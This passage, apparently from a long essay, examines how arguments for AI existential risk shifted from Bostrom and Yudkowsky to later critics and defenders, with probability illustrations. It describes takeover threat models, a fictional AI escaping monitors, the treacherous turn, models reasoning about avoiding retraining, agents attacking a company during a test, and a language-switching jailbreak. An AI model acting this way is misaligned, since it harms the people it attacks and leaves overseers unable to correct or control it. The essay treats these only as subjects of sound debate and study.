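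Hanson told AI Impacts that he and Yudkowsky had debated at length in the early years, but that Yudkowsky and his allies stopped engaging with their critics once they had funding and recognition. He said they would rush to respond when a famous person made a careless remark about AI at a conference, but left longer and more thoughtful criticism unanswered. Hanson considered himself one of the ignored critics, so he was not a neutral witness, but MIRI's 2014 reply to the Edge.org discussion fits the pattern he described.

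Hanson published his objections on a popular blog, so the fact that MIRI ignored him doesn't explain why other readers weren't persuaded. Part of the reason may be that he used the objections to argue that hardly anyone should work on the problem yet. Christiano, who worked on alignment full-time, made some of the same points. Readers who had built careers on AI risk could accept them from him without concluding that their careers were a mistake. If that is what happened, they judged the criticism partly by how believing it would affect them.

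Garfinkel thought the community should have put more effort into criticising the older arguments and restating them for machine learning in the few years after *Superintelligence* appeared. He didn't claim to know that the newer views were right. If they were wrong, he said, there must have been a more recent mistake. He thought somebody should study how the community's views had evolved, and said he was "still confused, overall".

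## Whether the older arguments were withdrawn, kept or taken up again

Only someone who has publicly made a claim can retract it, and they do so by saying publicly that they no longer believe it. If they just stop writing about it, they may still believe it as firmly as before. Restatements are harder to judge because a person may defend the same conclusion in new words while leaving out one of the old premises, and readers can find this out only by comparing the two texts.

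Several people said they had stopped accepting parts of the older argument, but none of them had invented it. Garfinkel said in 2020 that its central reasoning no longer convinced him, although worries about accidents had first drawn him to the subject. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research and once worked with Yudkowsky, described a similar change in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). (IABIED is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI.) Shlegeris wrote that around 2020, "right before I started changing my mind on takeoff speeds", he used to argue that people would build superintelligence in a world much like the present one, and that everyone would die as a result.

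Christiano's rise to prominence changed which arguments people heard most, but he was not withdrawing anything he had once defended. In 2018 he published his case against a sudden jump, and he had criticised other parts of MIRI's thinking since at least 2014.

In a note added to his 2019 post, Ngo withdrew his division of the arguments into six but kept the danger of maximisers as one part of a larger argument. He also changed his mind about how AI would develop, which he discussed with Yudkowsky in comments on one of his own documents (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021). Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo took him to mean that such a system would need a sharp change in how it thinks before it could reason reliably about unfamiliar problems. Ngo saw a continuous range between memorising and understanding, because he thought a system that has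 to store more and more patterns must begin to grasp what they have in common. He admitted that he had adopted this view after the fact and had been "closer to Eliezer's position before the GPTs".

The two also disagreed about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky and Christiano had. Ngo argued that human brains are too similar to chimpanzee brains, and evolved too quickly, for humans to think by a radically different method. He thought humans pulled ahead largely because they could pass knowledge on and build on it. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so he did not expect a later system to make a similar leap by discovering culture.

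Carl Shulman, another participant, pointed out that a small improvement in reliability could still have large effects. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step plan without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

Yudkowsky replied that someone could accept Ngo's continuous range and still doubt that systems like GPT-3 would ever reach human depth. He would not list the abilities these systems lacked, because he thought publishing a correct list would do the world no good. That may have been prudent, but it left others unable to check one of his main reasons for expecting a threshold.

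Bostrom has said the least about whether he still holds the older arguments. Since *Superintelligence* he has written mostly about other questions. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about what people would do with their lives if the arrival of superintelligence went well, but it doesn't withdraw his warning that it could go badly. He also had less to retract than Yudkowsky did. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, and his moderate category covers anything from months to years. If AI took three years to go from human level to far beyond it, that would fit what he wrote in 2014.

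### What MIRI kept

For years Yudkowsky doubted that neural networks had much potential, and he later said he had been wrong. He had also thought that stopping countries from building advanced AI chips would take international cooperation on the scale of the Second World War. In the 2021 discussion, he lowered that estimate to the scale of the First World War after Shulman pointed out that the whole industry depends on one company's chip-printing machines.

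Yudkowsky has not made a similar concession about the danger itself. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he listed dozens of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a passage from the essay in which he explains that he isn't asking for an AI with perfect values. He would settle for one that almost certainly wouldn't kill everyone, and he called even this "an overly large ask".

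MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) restates the AI risk argument for newcomers. It keeps Good's feedback loop, in which AI gets better at improving AI, as one of several reasons why systems won't stay near human level for long. It also cites Go, where it took programs about a year to go from never beating a professional to never losing to one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

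The argument about goals has changed more. MIRI claims that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing" as pursuing a goal, rather than trying to derive goals from a theorem about utility. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that an AI running a large engineering project would need the same persistence, because events will keep disrupting its plans. Shah's twitching robot is no objection to this argument, which is about what difficult work requires, because the robot couldn't run such a project.

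MIRI also changed its account of where a bad goal would come from. It now considers inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into a system at all, more fundamental than choosing the right goal. In its view, developers are nowhere near being able to cause a King Midas disaster, because Midas at least got what he wished for. MIRI has therefore kept its conclusion and still thinks a wrong goal is dangerous, but it no longer expects that goal to usually be one that designers wrote down. Two years earlier, Barnett had started a long argument about whether MIRI ever expected that.

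### The 2023 dispute over human values

When GPT-4 came out, people could give it loosely worded instructions, and it usually did what they meant. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than they had before. He distinguished three things an AI might do:

- Understand human values. It might do this without revealing what it had understood.
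- Provide a function that people can consult, which tells them how good or bad any outcome is.
- Care about human values, so that it acts on them.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he thought MIRI had also considered specifying the function a hard problem in its own right, and that GPT-4 was close to solving it, at least to the standard of an ordinary person's judgement.

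Much in the older texts supports him. In the essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagined someone asking a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. They wish for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out. Yudkowsky explained that the wish left out most of what the person cared about: "We value many things, and no they are not reducible to valuing happiness". Soares wrote in 2016 that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

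In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about".

But MIRI's technical agenda of 2017 supports the other side. It warned that a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" would not necessarily pursue them, just as people use contraceptives even though they understand that evolution made sex pleasant for the sake of reproduction. The agenda also did not expect anyone to write human values down by hand. It compared the problem to recognising cats in pictures, where nobody can program the rule directly but a system can learn it from examples.

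Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said he had never thought, since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. In his argument, the complexity of wishes mattered at a later step. Developers have to get a goal into the AI's preferences, which he thinks is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions, and a complicated goal gives them more to get exactly right. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting and had warned readers not to attribute it to him.

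One reader summarized the remaining disagreement in terms that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In this summary, Yudkowsky holds that human values are a small target, so an AI won't come to care about them by luck. Barnett's view is that developers no longer have to describe the target in detail, because they can tell the AI to ask GPT what is good.

A defender of MIRI objected that an instruction to call a random telephone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others replied that a language model is much more useful than a stranger because it can read everything about a decision, work as fast as the system it advises, and even be part of that system.

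Barnett has the stronger historical argument, because Soares did present an incomplete objective as a main difficulty. But MIRI did not invent the distinction between knowing and caring after GPT-4 appeared, since the 2017 agenda contains it. The older texts show that MIRI expected two problems, but not how much of the total difficulty each one made up. Barnett roughly caricatures MIRI's later position as the view that making an AI care about any chosen goal is 99% of the problem. If it is, good news about the other 1% hardly matters. If the two problems were equally hard, that news should have made MIRI much more optimistic.

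One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people in general science, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI". But MIRI's side still saw no way to turn skill with language into much more safety. A critic suggested making systems reason in written English so that people could read their thoughts. The reply was that this might help a little without solving a major part of the problem. Another commenter thought the success of deep learning was bad news overall, because nobody can see clearly what happens inside a neural network.

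In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, although they could presumably have told anyone who asked that people don't want an AI to do that. The attack is evidence that making systems act on what they know is still difficult, as MIRI had said. It doesn't settle whether MIRI once expected that giving them the knowledge would be difficult too.

### The 2025 dispute over the sudden jump

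Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In the book, written for general readers, they argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will cause human extinction. Clara Collier, who said she too worries about superintelligent AI, objected in her review for Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible* (2025), that their case depended on a fast takeoff but the book barely mentioned one.

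Collier objected to the sentence "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She argued that if AI improves smoothly, people can learn from each generation of systems before they build the next. They get only one attempt, in her view, if superintelligence is so different from earlier AI that the earlier work teaches them nothing. She also recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but AI has spent years in that range.

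Yudkowsky told her, after seeing an earlier version of the review, that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied at greater length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agreed that MIRI had talked about rapid self-improvement since its early days, but said that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written the book's story of an AI takeover without it. The AIs in the story can't improve themselves much until after they have disempowered humanity. The book's argument also doesn't require one AI to win. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, "It doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough", and in their online supplement they said it was hard to tell whether one AI would dominate.

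According to Harms, Yudkowsky still thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, and would still guess that a very rapid takeoff ends with one AI in charge. But he has changed the role of these beliefs in his argument. In 2008, his case for concern relied heavily on a machine that improves itself and outpaces everyone else. The 2025 version is meant to lead people who reject that scenario to the same conclusion.

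Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers already know a good deal about spacecraft, which would help them deflect it, but they would have only one attempt because a failure would kill everyone. Similarly, he thought, work on weaker AI can be useful, and people will learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they will still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

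In the comments, Collier withdrew her wording about an intelligence explosion, which she now considered inaccurate, but maintained that the book's argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity". She thought that Harms had assumed the point in dispute by defining the danger as a superintelligence able to take over the world. In her view, an AI might far exceed human experts and still be unable to do that. The plans in MIRI's stories often involve engineering new organisms, for example, and biologists had told her that this would take many slow experiments in the real world. What happened while AI was better than experts but unable to take over would depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

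They then argued about the story. In the book, a company called Galvanic lets an AI called Sable think overnight for sixteen hours, and "A new sort of mind begins to think." Sable works out how to escape its safeguards, partly because it starts thinking in a way its monitors can't follow. Collier thought this was plainly a jump. Another commenter pointed to a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Sable's thoughts are unprecedented and answer "Not really", since AI models had been caught thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. On this reading, Sable has the same tendencies as earlier systems but is the first one clever enough to succeed.

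Collier replied that if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, developers ought to have learned something useful from those models. Yudkowsky and Soares describe existing safeguards as shallow tricks and an advanced AI's abilities as deep. Collier thought they were using these adjectives in place of an argument. The commenter answered that companies have been surprised many times when safeguards failed. The book gives examples, such as models that refused to give drug recipes in English but gave them in Portuguese. Collier found this more persuasive than the story. She said it was a reason to be very careful, but not proof that every future safeguard must fail.

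Shlegeris identified what the book needs in place of a jump. He largely accepted that building superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, would be disastrous. To get from there to the claim in the title, he thought, one has to add one of two premises:

- People will build superintelligence in a world much like today's, perhaps because it comes very soon or because weaker AI changes little beforehand.
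- People will build it in a very different world, with years of experience of powerful AI, but the differences won't be enough to save them.

Around 2020, Shlegeris argued from the premise that the world would be much the same when powerful AI arrived. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would be one reason to believe this. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares now rely on the claim that the differences won't matter. He rejects that claim and complained that they say almost nothing in its defence.

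The case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't seem to need a sudden jump in capability, but without one it needs some other reason why years of work on weaker systems would fail. One possible reason is the treacherous turn, in which weak systems behave well because they know they would lose a conflict with humans. Harms raised this possibility, and said he couldn't tell whether the first dangerous AI would differ from current models in this way. That uncertainty justifies serious concern, but it is harder to see how it supports the near certainty in the book's title. Collier said she would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone would die.

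### MacAskill and the return of the intelligence explosion

William MacAskill also criticised the book, and Bensinger replied to his review. MacAskill responded that the risk of an AI takeover was "high, but not extremely high", for example 1% to 40%. He had heard the defence that Yudkowsky considers present safety work insufficient, not irrelevant. But he asked how anyone could be so confident that it was insufficient, when future researchers might have help from AI systems nearly as capable as people, and extra time gained by keeping those systems under control.

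Five years after AI Impacts' interviews, people in this small field were still misjudging what their colleagues believed. Bensinger, for example, had thought MacAskill was fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris told him this was a caricature, and that MacAskill considered the situation frightening and the AI companies reckless. Bensinger conceded that he had been too confident in his reading, but he also blamed MacAskill for playing down his own worries.

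He had also misjudged MacAskill's view of self-improvement, which had changed a great deal. MacAskill had attended seminars on the draft of *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the seminars had seemed "pie-in-the-sky" to him and that he had expected the book to have little impact, though it proved influential. In 2019, he reported that he had lost much of his confidence in the case for discontinuous progress. By 2025, he took an intelligence explosion seriously enough to make preparing for one his main work.

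In 2017 he had doubted that the present could be an exceptionally important time in history, because any given period is unlikely to be. He said his view shifted after he informally compared predictions based on long-run averages with predictions from people who reasoned in detail about how a particular process worked. The detailed reasoning had done better on the spread of COVID-19, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He wished he had kept a formal record, and acknowledged that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, mostly don't share his present views.

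MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade even without recursive self-improvement. In the interview, MacAskill estimated that human research effort grows by 4% or 5% a year, doubling in about fifteen years. He estimated that better algorithms alone make AI about ten times more efficient each year, doubling its efficiency every three or four months. Once AI does most of the research, he argued, total research effort will grow at something closer to AI's rate.

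He does think that self-improvement will probably add to this. With Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, he distinguished three feedback loops:

- Software: AI designs better algorithms, which produce better AI.
- Chip technology: AI designs better chips, which give it more computing power for the same money.
- Chip production: AI and robots build factories that make more chips and more robots, without human labour.

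The software loop is the closest to what Good and Yudkowsky described, and it could start soonest because companies can copy a better algorithm at once. But Davidson, who has modelled it in detail, gives it only about an even chance of sustaining itself. If doubling the research effort makes AI software only 1.5 times better, the better software adds to the research effort, but the next improvement is only about 27%, and the one after that about 15%. The gains keep shrinking, and the software ends up roughly 2.7 times better than at the start. Progress would accelerate only if each doubling of effort more than doubled the quality of the software.

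MacAskill considers the production loop more certain. Two automated factories make about twice as much as one, and if some of what they make also improves the next factories, growth will speed up. But this loop would start later because factories take time to build.

For software, MacAskill's best guess is that AI able to do all AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger explosion. This is mild by Yudkowsky's standards, and MacAskill has taken up only part of the older argument. He expects feedback and rapid progress, but doesn't assume that one project wins or that AI maximises an explicit goal. He also expects serious trouble even if alignment succeeds, because governments would have to deal with new weapons and would-be dictators much faster than they can now make decisions.

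Kokotajlo and his colleagues had reached a similar position in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In it, several competing AI projects become more capable over a few years and AI research speeds itself up. Arguing against Collier, Harms cited it as an example of an intelligence explosion that follows from extending existing trends.

People who share the premise can still want opposite policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. MacAskill wants to slow the explosion once it begins, but he leans towards thinking somewhat faster progress now is mildly good. He argues that if the explosion started sooner, developers would have less computing power to put into it, so it would take longer and people would have more time to react.

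One reader of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* complained that MacAskill and Moorhouse had assumed people could keep superintelligence under control. If they can't, the reader argued, a takeover will come first and the other problems in the paper won't arise. Moorhouse replied by comparing a pessimist who puts the chance of a takeover at 60% with an optimist who puts it at 1%. Other things being equal, the pessimist should consider work on preventing a takeover sixty times as important as the optimist does. But the pessimist still sees a 40% chance of no takeover, against the optimist's 99%, and so should value work on the other problems about 0.4 times as much. The reader put the chance of a takeover at about 90% and was not persuaded.

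## What a change of reasons says about a conclusion

In 2025 Yudkowsky and MacAskill both thought AI might cause a catastrophe, but neither relied on quite the argument that *Superintelligence* had made famous. Garfinkel in 2018 and Ngo in 2019 had described this sort of pattern as a possible sign of motivated reasoning, in which people start from a conclusion they like and then look for arguments that lead to it. In full, the suspicion goes like this:

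1. People who worry about AI still think it is exceptionally dangerous.
2. The reasons they give have changed.
3. If the old reasons had led them to the conclusion, they would have become less worried when those reasons failed.
4. So the conclusion probably came first, and people found the reasons afterwards.
5. So the conclusion deserves less confidence than they have in it.

Neither of them took the argument this far, though Garfinkel suggested several possible motives. AI is more fun to talk about than most causes, and it is a surprising answer to the question of what matters most. An interest in it had also become part of effective altruist culture. He thought experience would do little to correct these biases, because people trying to influence the distant future can't find out soon whether they succeeded.

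### Whether the conclusion stayed the same

Some people became less worried when they stopped believing the older argument. According to the Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, four of the optimists AI Impacts had interviewed were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that his estimate of the probability of an existential accident had dropped roughly tenfold. He had become more concerned about other dangers from AI, but not enough to offset the drop.

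Garfinkel still supported work on AI. A conclusion like "this deserves more work" can remain true after almost any change in the arguments, because it is true at a 20% risk of catastrophe and arguably still true at 2%. That people kept believing it is therefore weak evidence of bias. Whether their estimates of the danger changed is a better test, and Garfinkel's estimate changed a lot.

The suspicion also treats a field as if it were one person. A hundred researchers might worry about AI because they expect a sudden jump. Sixty of them could then stop expecting one, stop worrying and take other jobs, while sixty new people arrive who are worried about war. The field would be the same size and most of its reasons would be new, yet nobody would have kept a conclusion after losing the reason for it. People who leave a field also tend to stop writing about it, so those who remain will look more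 steadfast than the original hundred were.

Concern can also grow without new arguments. At an effective altruism conference in 2018, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours remarked to Nick Beckstead that there had been a distinct movement since 2012 towards existential risk and the long-term future, although few of the arguments were new (Beckstead and Wiblin (2018), *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*). This suggests that a community's level of concern may not follow its published arguments very closely in either direction, though the explanation could be innocent, since people may need years to absorb an unfamiliar argument.

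It is also uncertain whether a conclusion deserves less confidence because it came before the arguments for it. Mathematicians often believe a theorem long before anyone can prove it. In the interview, Garfinkel compared himself to someone who reads a published proof and finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. Such a reader shouldn't decide that the theorem is false, because someone may be able to fill the gaps or do without the assumption, but the reader doesn't have a proof until someone does.

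### How much the new arguments would have to add

A person can lose a reason, gain another and reasonably end up as worried as before. The following numbers are only an illustration. A researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI capability will jump suddenly. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it does and 2% if it doesn't:

Total risk = (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.11

She then reads Christiano and decides that a jump is less likely, with a 10% chance. Later she reads about influence-seeking systems and gradual disempowerment, and decides that the risk without a jump is higher than she thought, at 10%.

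| | Chance of a jump | Risk with a jump | Risk without a jump | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| After she doubts the jump | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| After she accepts the new arguments | 10% | 20% | 10% | 11% |

At first, ten of the eleven percentage points came from worlds with a jump. In the end, nine of the eleven come from worlds without one. She has the same conclusion for almost entirely different reasons, and there is nothing wrong with her reasoning if the new arguments really justify a fivefold increase in the risk without a jump. (How well those arguments hold up is a separate matter.)

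Whether such an increase is reasonable depends partly on where the original 2% came from. If she chose it after thinking carefully about slow disasters, she had already counted them, so a clearer description of them shouldn't make the figure five times larger. If the 2% was a guess about something she had hardly considered, a large increase is much easier to defend.

Between losing the old reason and finding the new one, she should have been about a third as worried as before. If she stayed just as worried, sure that a new argument would turn up, then the arguments did not determine how worried she was.

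A conclusion can outlive the reasons first given for it, with or without new evidence. Alfred Wegener argued in the 1910s that the continents move, but the forces he proposed were far too weak to move them. Most geologists rejected his theory until the 1960s, when evidence from the sea floor persuaded them and they adopted a different mechanism. Doctors bled their patients for centuries to balance the four humours. By the early nineteenth century few still believed in the humours, but many doctors went on bleeding patients to treat inflammation, without waiting for new evidence that it worked.

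People who worry about AI fall somewhere between the two. Many of them lowered their estimates, as Garfinkel did, but the field kept recruiting while the newer arguments were still only a few blog posts. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe now range from a few per cent to near certainty. It would be very suspicious if everyone had kept the same estimate as before, because there is no reason for the new arguments to raise it by exactly as much as the weakening of the old ones lowered it.

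### Whether a shift is evidence at all

Ngo and a commenter disagreed about whether the changes he had listed were evidence against the importance of AI safety. Ngo thought they were weak evidence against it if they came from new people who disagreed with the founders or from founders who had changed their minds. The commenter answered that even an important field would have some of both, so a shift is evidence only if it is larger than one would expect in such a field. The commenter didn't think this shift was that large. Ngo replied that the expected amount was not a special threshold, and that he should become slightly less confident in the field's importance because he had found more change than he had thought there was.

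Suppose that a field with a sound case has a 60% chance of changing its main arguments within ten years, and a field with a weak case has an 80% chance. Out of 100 fields of each kind, 60 sound ones and 80 weak ones would change their arguments, while 40 sound ones and 20 weak ones would not. If a particular field is equally likely to be either kind, a change in its arguments lowers the chance that its case is sound from 50% to 60 out of 140, or about 43%. If its arguments don't change, the chance rises to 40 out of 60, or about 67%.

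The commenter's test gives the wrong answer here. A sound field would probably change its arguments, so the change is no more than one would expect, yet it still lowers the probability that the field is sound from 50% to 43%. The size of the drop depends on how much more often weak fields change their arguments than sound ones do.

The commenter has a better point about the size of a shift, as a slightly more detailed version shows:

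| Size of the shift | Chance if the case is sound | Chance if the case is weak | Probability that the case is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Moderate | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Large | 10% | 30% | 25% |

In this version a moderate shift is no evidence either way, even though a sound field is more likely to have a small shift than a moderate one. The commenter was right that there is a break-even size, but finding it requires looking at unsound fields as well. Ngo can also be right. If he had believed the shift was small, he should have been 62.5% confident, and he should drop to 50% on learning that it was moderate. His confidence falls because he has corrected a mistake about the field, whereas someone who knew nothing about the field would not be swayed by a moderate shift.

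Nobody has measured the real percentages, and it isn't clear whether a change of arguments should raise or lower confidence in a conclusion. Some movements with weak cases never change their arguments, because their members don't allow anyone to question them. If weak fields had only a 40% chance of changing and sound ones still had 60%, a shift would raise the probability that a field is sound from 50% to 60%. I. J. Good's successors did argue with one another in public. The shift alone seems to justify a change of only a few percentage points in either direction, and reading the arguments themselves provides much better evidence.

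### Nuclear weapons and independent routes

Beth Barnes's comparison with nuclear weapons offers an innocent explanation for the change in arguments, since people in an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s could have had quite different fears and all been right to worry. Ngo added in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that other fears would probably have been credible then and seem silly only in hindsight. A movement can evidently be right about a danger even if several of its arguments are bad.

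The comparison explains why people might have many reasons at once, but Ngo and Garfinkel were worried about reasons that replace one another. Their concern would apply to the 1930s movement if its members had first feared a runaway chain reaction, then learned from physicists that it was very unlikely, and then announced that the real problem was political instability. They would still have been right about the bomb, but an outsider in 1940 would have had good reason to ask how carefully they had thought about politics.

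It also matters that everyone knows how dangerous nuclear weapons turned out to be. In the 1970s, biologists had several fears about moving genes between organisms, including that altered bacteria would escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance. They paused some experiments in 1974 and later relaxed many of their rules. So far, none of these fears has come true on the scale they imagined. People can therefore have a variety of worries whether the danger is great or much smaller.

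Another reply is that a conclusion is stronger when several independent arguments support it. Garfinkel's talk prompted a forum post, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, where one commenter called the case for AI risk "highly disjunctive", meaning that any one of many arguments would be enough. The commenter thought that anyone who studied the details would probably find at least one convincing. If five independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

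But the arguments about AI share premises. Nearly all of them assume AI will become extremely powerful, and most assume people won't be able to correct it in time. Suppose all five arguments depend on one premise that has a 20% chance of being true, and each argument has a 50% chance of being right if the premise is true. Each argument still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is right is now only about 19%. Adding more arguments that depend on the same premise could not raise it above 20%. Ngo's own list became less varied in this way when he decided four of its items were parts of one core argument.

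People who study the details might also find something convincing just because they have read more arguments. If ten arguments were all worthless but each persuaded a random fifth of its readers, about 89% of the people who read all ten would accept at least one. The same small group of people also wrote, discussed and corrected most of the arguments about AI, so a mistake common in that group could appear in all of them.

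The remaining reply is that researchers in young fields change their arguments because they learn things. The forum post partly supports this. Its author thought Garfinkel's warning about justification drift was apt, and that the case for MIRI's view increasingly relied on two ideas. One was that training might produce a system with its own objective. The other came from adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a neural network misreads them, which suggest that networks learn flawed versions of human concepts. The author found both arguments quite good but far from conclusive. Adversarial examples are an experimental discovery about real networks, so researchers who start to worry about them are responding to evidence. The decline in belief in a sudden jump is harder to describe as learning of this kind, because the main objections used very little that was new.

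### Who looks for mistakes

People who already believe something usually work harder to support it than to refute it. They can rely on opponents to look for the flaws, but in this case most opponents didn't engage. Garfinkel, who had complained of this in his talk, thought sceptics without expertise might be afraid of sounding ignorant. The forum post said "We have no good critics" and suggested that well-known sceptics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments so obviously wrong that they didn't bother with a detailed reply.

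One commenter said a serious critic should know the arguments in *Superintelligence*, treat the problem as one that somebody has to solve, and expect to answer replies or change position. These requirements are sensible, but they exclude most of the people who disagree. If a hundred people start the book and ninety stop because they find the opening chapters too weak, the ten who finish will mostly be believers, and only those ten can qualify. Another commenter, who sometimes wrote sceptically about AI doom, complained that it was hard to get any reply at all.

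Someone then asked when a lack of good criticism should count as evidence that a position is right. The answer was that it depends on how many people have had reason to look for flaws. Nobody has a good objection to 2 + 2 = 4, and since everyone uses arithmetic, somebody would have noticed a mistake. For a claim that few people know or care about, there may be good objections that nobody has thought of or written down.

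Garfinkel gave two further reasons why silence means little here. In the interview he said that readers who noticed a gap in the older argument often assumed that someone more expert had filled it, perhaps in a private document. As more people accepted the argument for this reason, others took its popularity as a sign that experts had checked it. He also pointed out that a false argument can be very hard to refute when its concepts are vague. Everyone could see that Zeno was wrong when he argued in ancient Greece that motion is impossible, but Garfinkel thought nobody could clearly explain the mistake until about 1900. He therefore thought a clumsy common-sense objection, such as "people usually fix safety problems as they go along", deserves some weight even against a more sophisticated argument.

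The imbalance lasted well beyond 2019. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that critics of the idea that AI poses an existential risk were well represented in newspapers and on social media, but that hardly any scholarly work developed their position rigorously. They therefore reconstructed three popular objections so that philosophers could examine them. One was that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Part of their reply was that there was no evidence such talk had caused the rise in AI investment, and that the success of ChatGPT explained it more simply.

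Still, people inside the field found several of the older argument's weakest points. One commenter on the forum post thought the best internal criticism came from people like Christiano, who broadly accepted the concern but disagreed about many details. A community that cared only about defending its conclusion would have had little reason to publish such criticism or be persuaded by it. But critics who share the concern are more likely to question how a catastrophe would happen than whether one is likely enough to worry about. The community's self-criticism therefore did more to replace the arguments than to test the conclusion they shared.

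### What funders and researchers could do about it

Garfinkel was mainly concerned about what people did because of the arguments. In the interview, he said he had doubts about the detailed older arguments, and that the newer ones he was more sympathetic to were mostly a couple of blog posts from the past year. If those posts had been the whole case, he would not have felt comfortable recommending that donors spend millions of dollars or that large numbers of people change careers. He asked listeners to imagine that the evidence for climate change consisted of a few blog posts, some conversations and one book that many people had moved away from. He thought everyone would find that unsatisfactory and should feel the same about AI.

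He drew fairly moderate advice from this. A machine-learning researcher who cared about the long-term future would probably do well to work on alignment, but someone who was drawn to biology and wanted to prevent pandemics should not feel pressure to switch to AI. He also worried that people would take his doubts as a reason to spend less on AI safety overall, so at the end of the episode he said that making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more than everything ever spent on AI safety and governance research with the long term in mind. He thought the field deserved at least five times the film's budget.

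In the 2020 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel acknowledged that the community might have given AI about the right amount of money and attention anyway, because so few people had been working on it in 2017. He thought people should still be nervous if they had made the right decisions for the wrong reasons. One participant suggested looking for specific grants or career changes that had been mistakes and tracing what led to them, since it is hard to change what the average member of a movement believes.

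How good an argument has to be depends on what it is used for. Ngo relied on a fairly low standard when he defended the field in a comment that an economics blog republished (Ngo (2023), *From the comments, on AI safety*). He agreed that researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. His own paper was meant to show that power-seeking AI was a credible scientific hypothesis, and he thought most people who found it credible would agree that it should be a research priority.

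That is reasonable for research, which costs little compared with the possible harm and may show that the danger is small. The imaginary researcher's 3.8% would be more than enough to justify it. A worldwide halt to AI development would be much harder to justify on the same grounds, because it would be very expensive if the hypothesis were false. People who ask for more drastic measures need better arguments than the ones that support only more research.

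Adamczewski asked people who prioritise AI to say which argument is crucial for them. He thought this would help others judge the strength of the case, choose between kinds of work and avoid misunderstandings with outsiders. Someone who fears a sudden jump has reason to fund alignment research now, since there may be no time for it later. Someone who fears war between great powers might do better to fund diplomacy. If both say only that they are worried about AI, a donor can't tell which work they are recommending, and a sceptic may refute an argument that neither believes.

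In the interview, Garfinkel similarly asked for more researchers to write down their personal case for worrying about AI, even if they repeated one another, because people often discover a gap in an argument only when they try to write it out. Publishing the case also exposes it to readers the researchers would never have met. Circulating a document privately first can discourage those readers from commenting. One reader of Adamczewski's summary guessed that it had already circulated among colleagues, and felt discouraged from commenting because somebody had probably made the same points there.

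Statements like these would also make motivated reasoning easier to detect, especially if people added what would change their minds. A researcher might write in 2026 that she puts the risk at 11%, mostly because AI systems could learn to hide their goals, and that she would halve her estimate if developers could reliably read those goals. If developers can do so by 2030 and she still says 11%, she will have to explain what other risks made up the difference.
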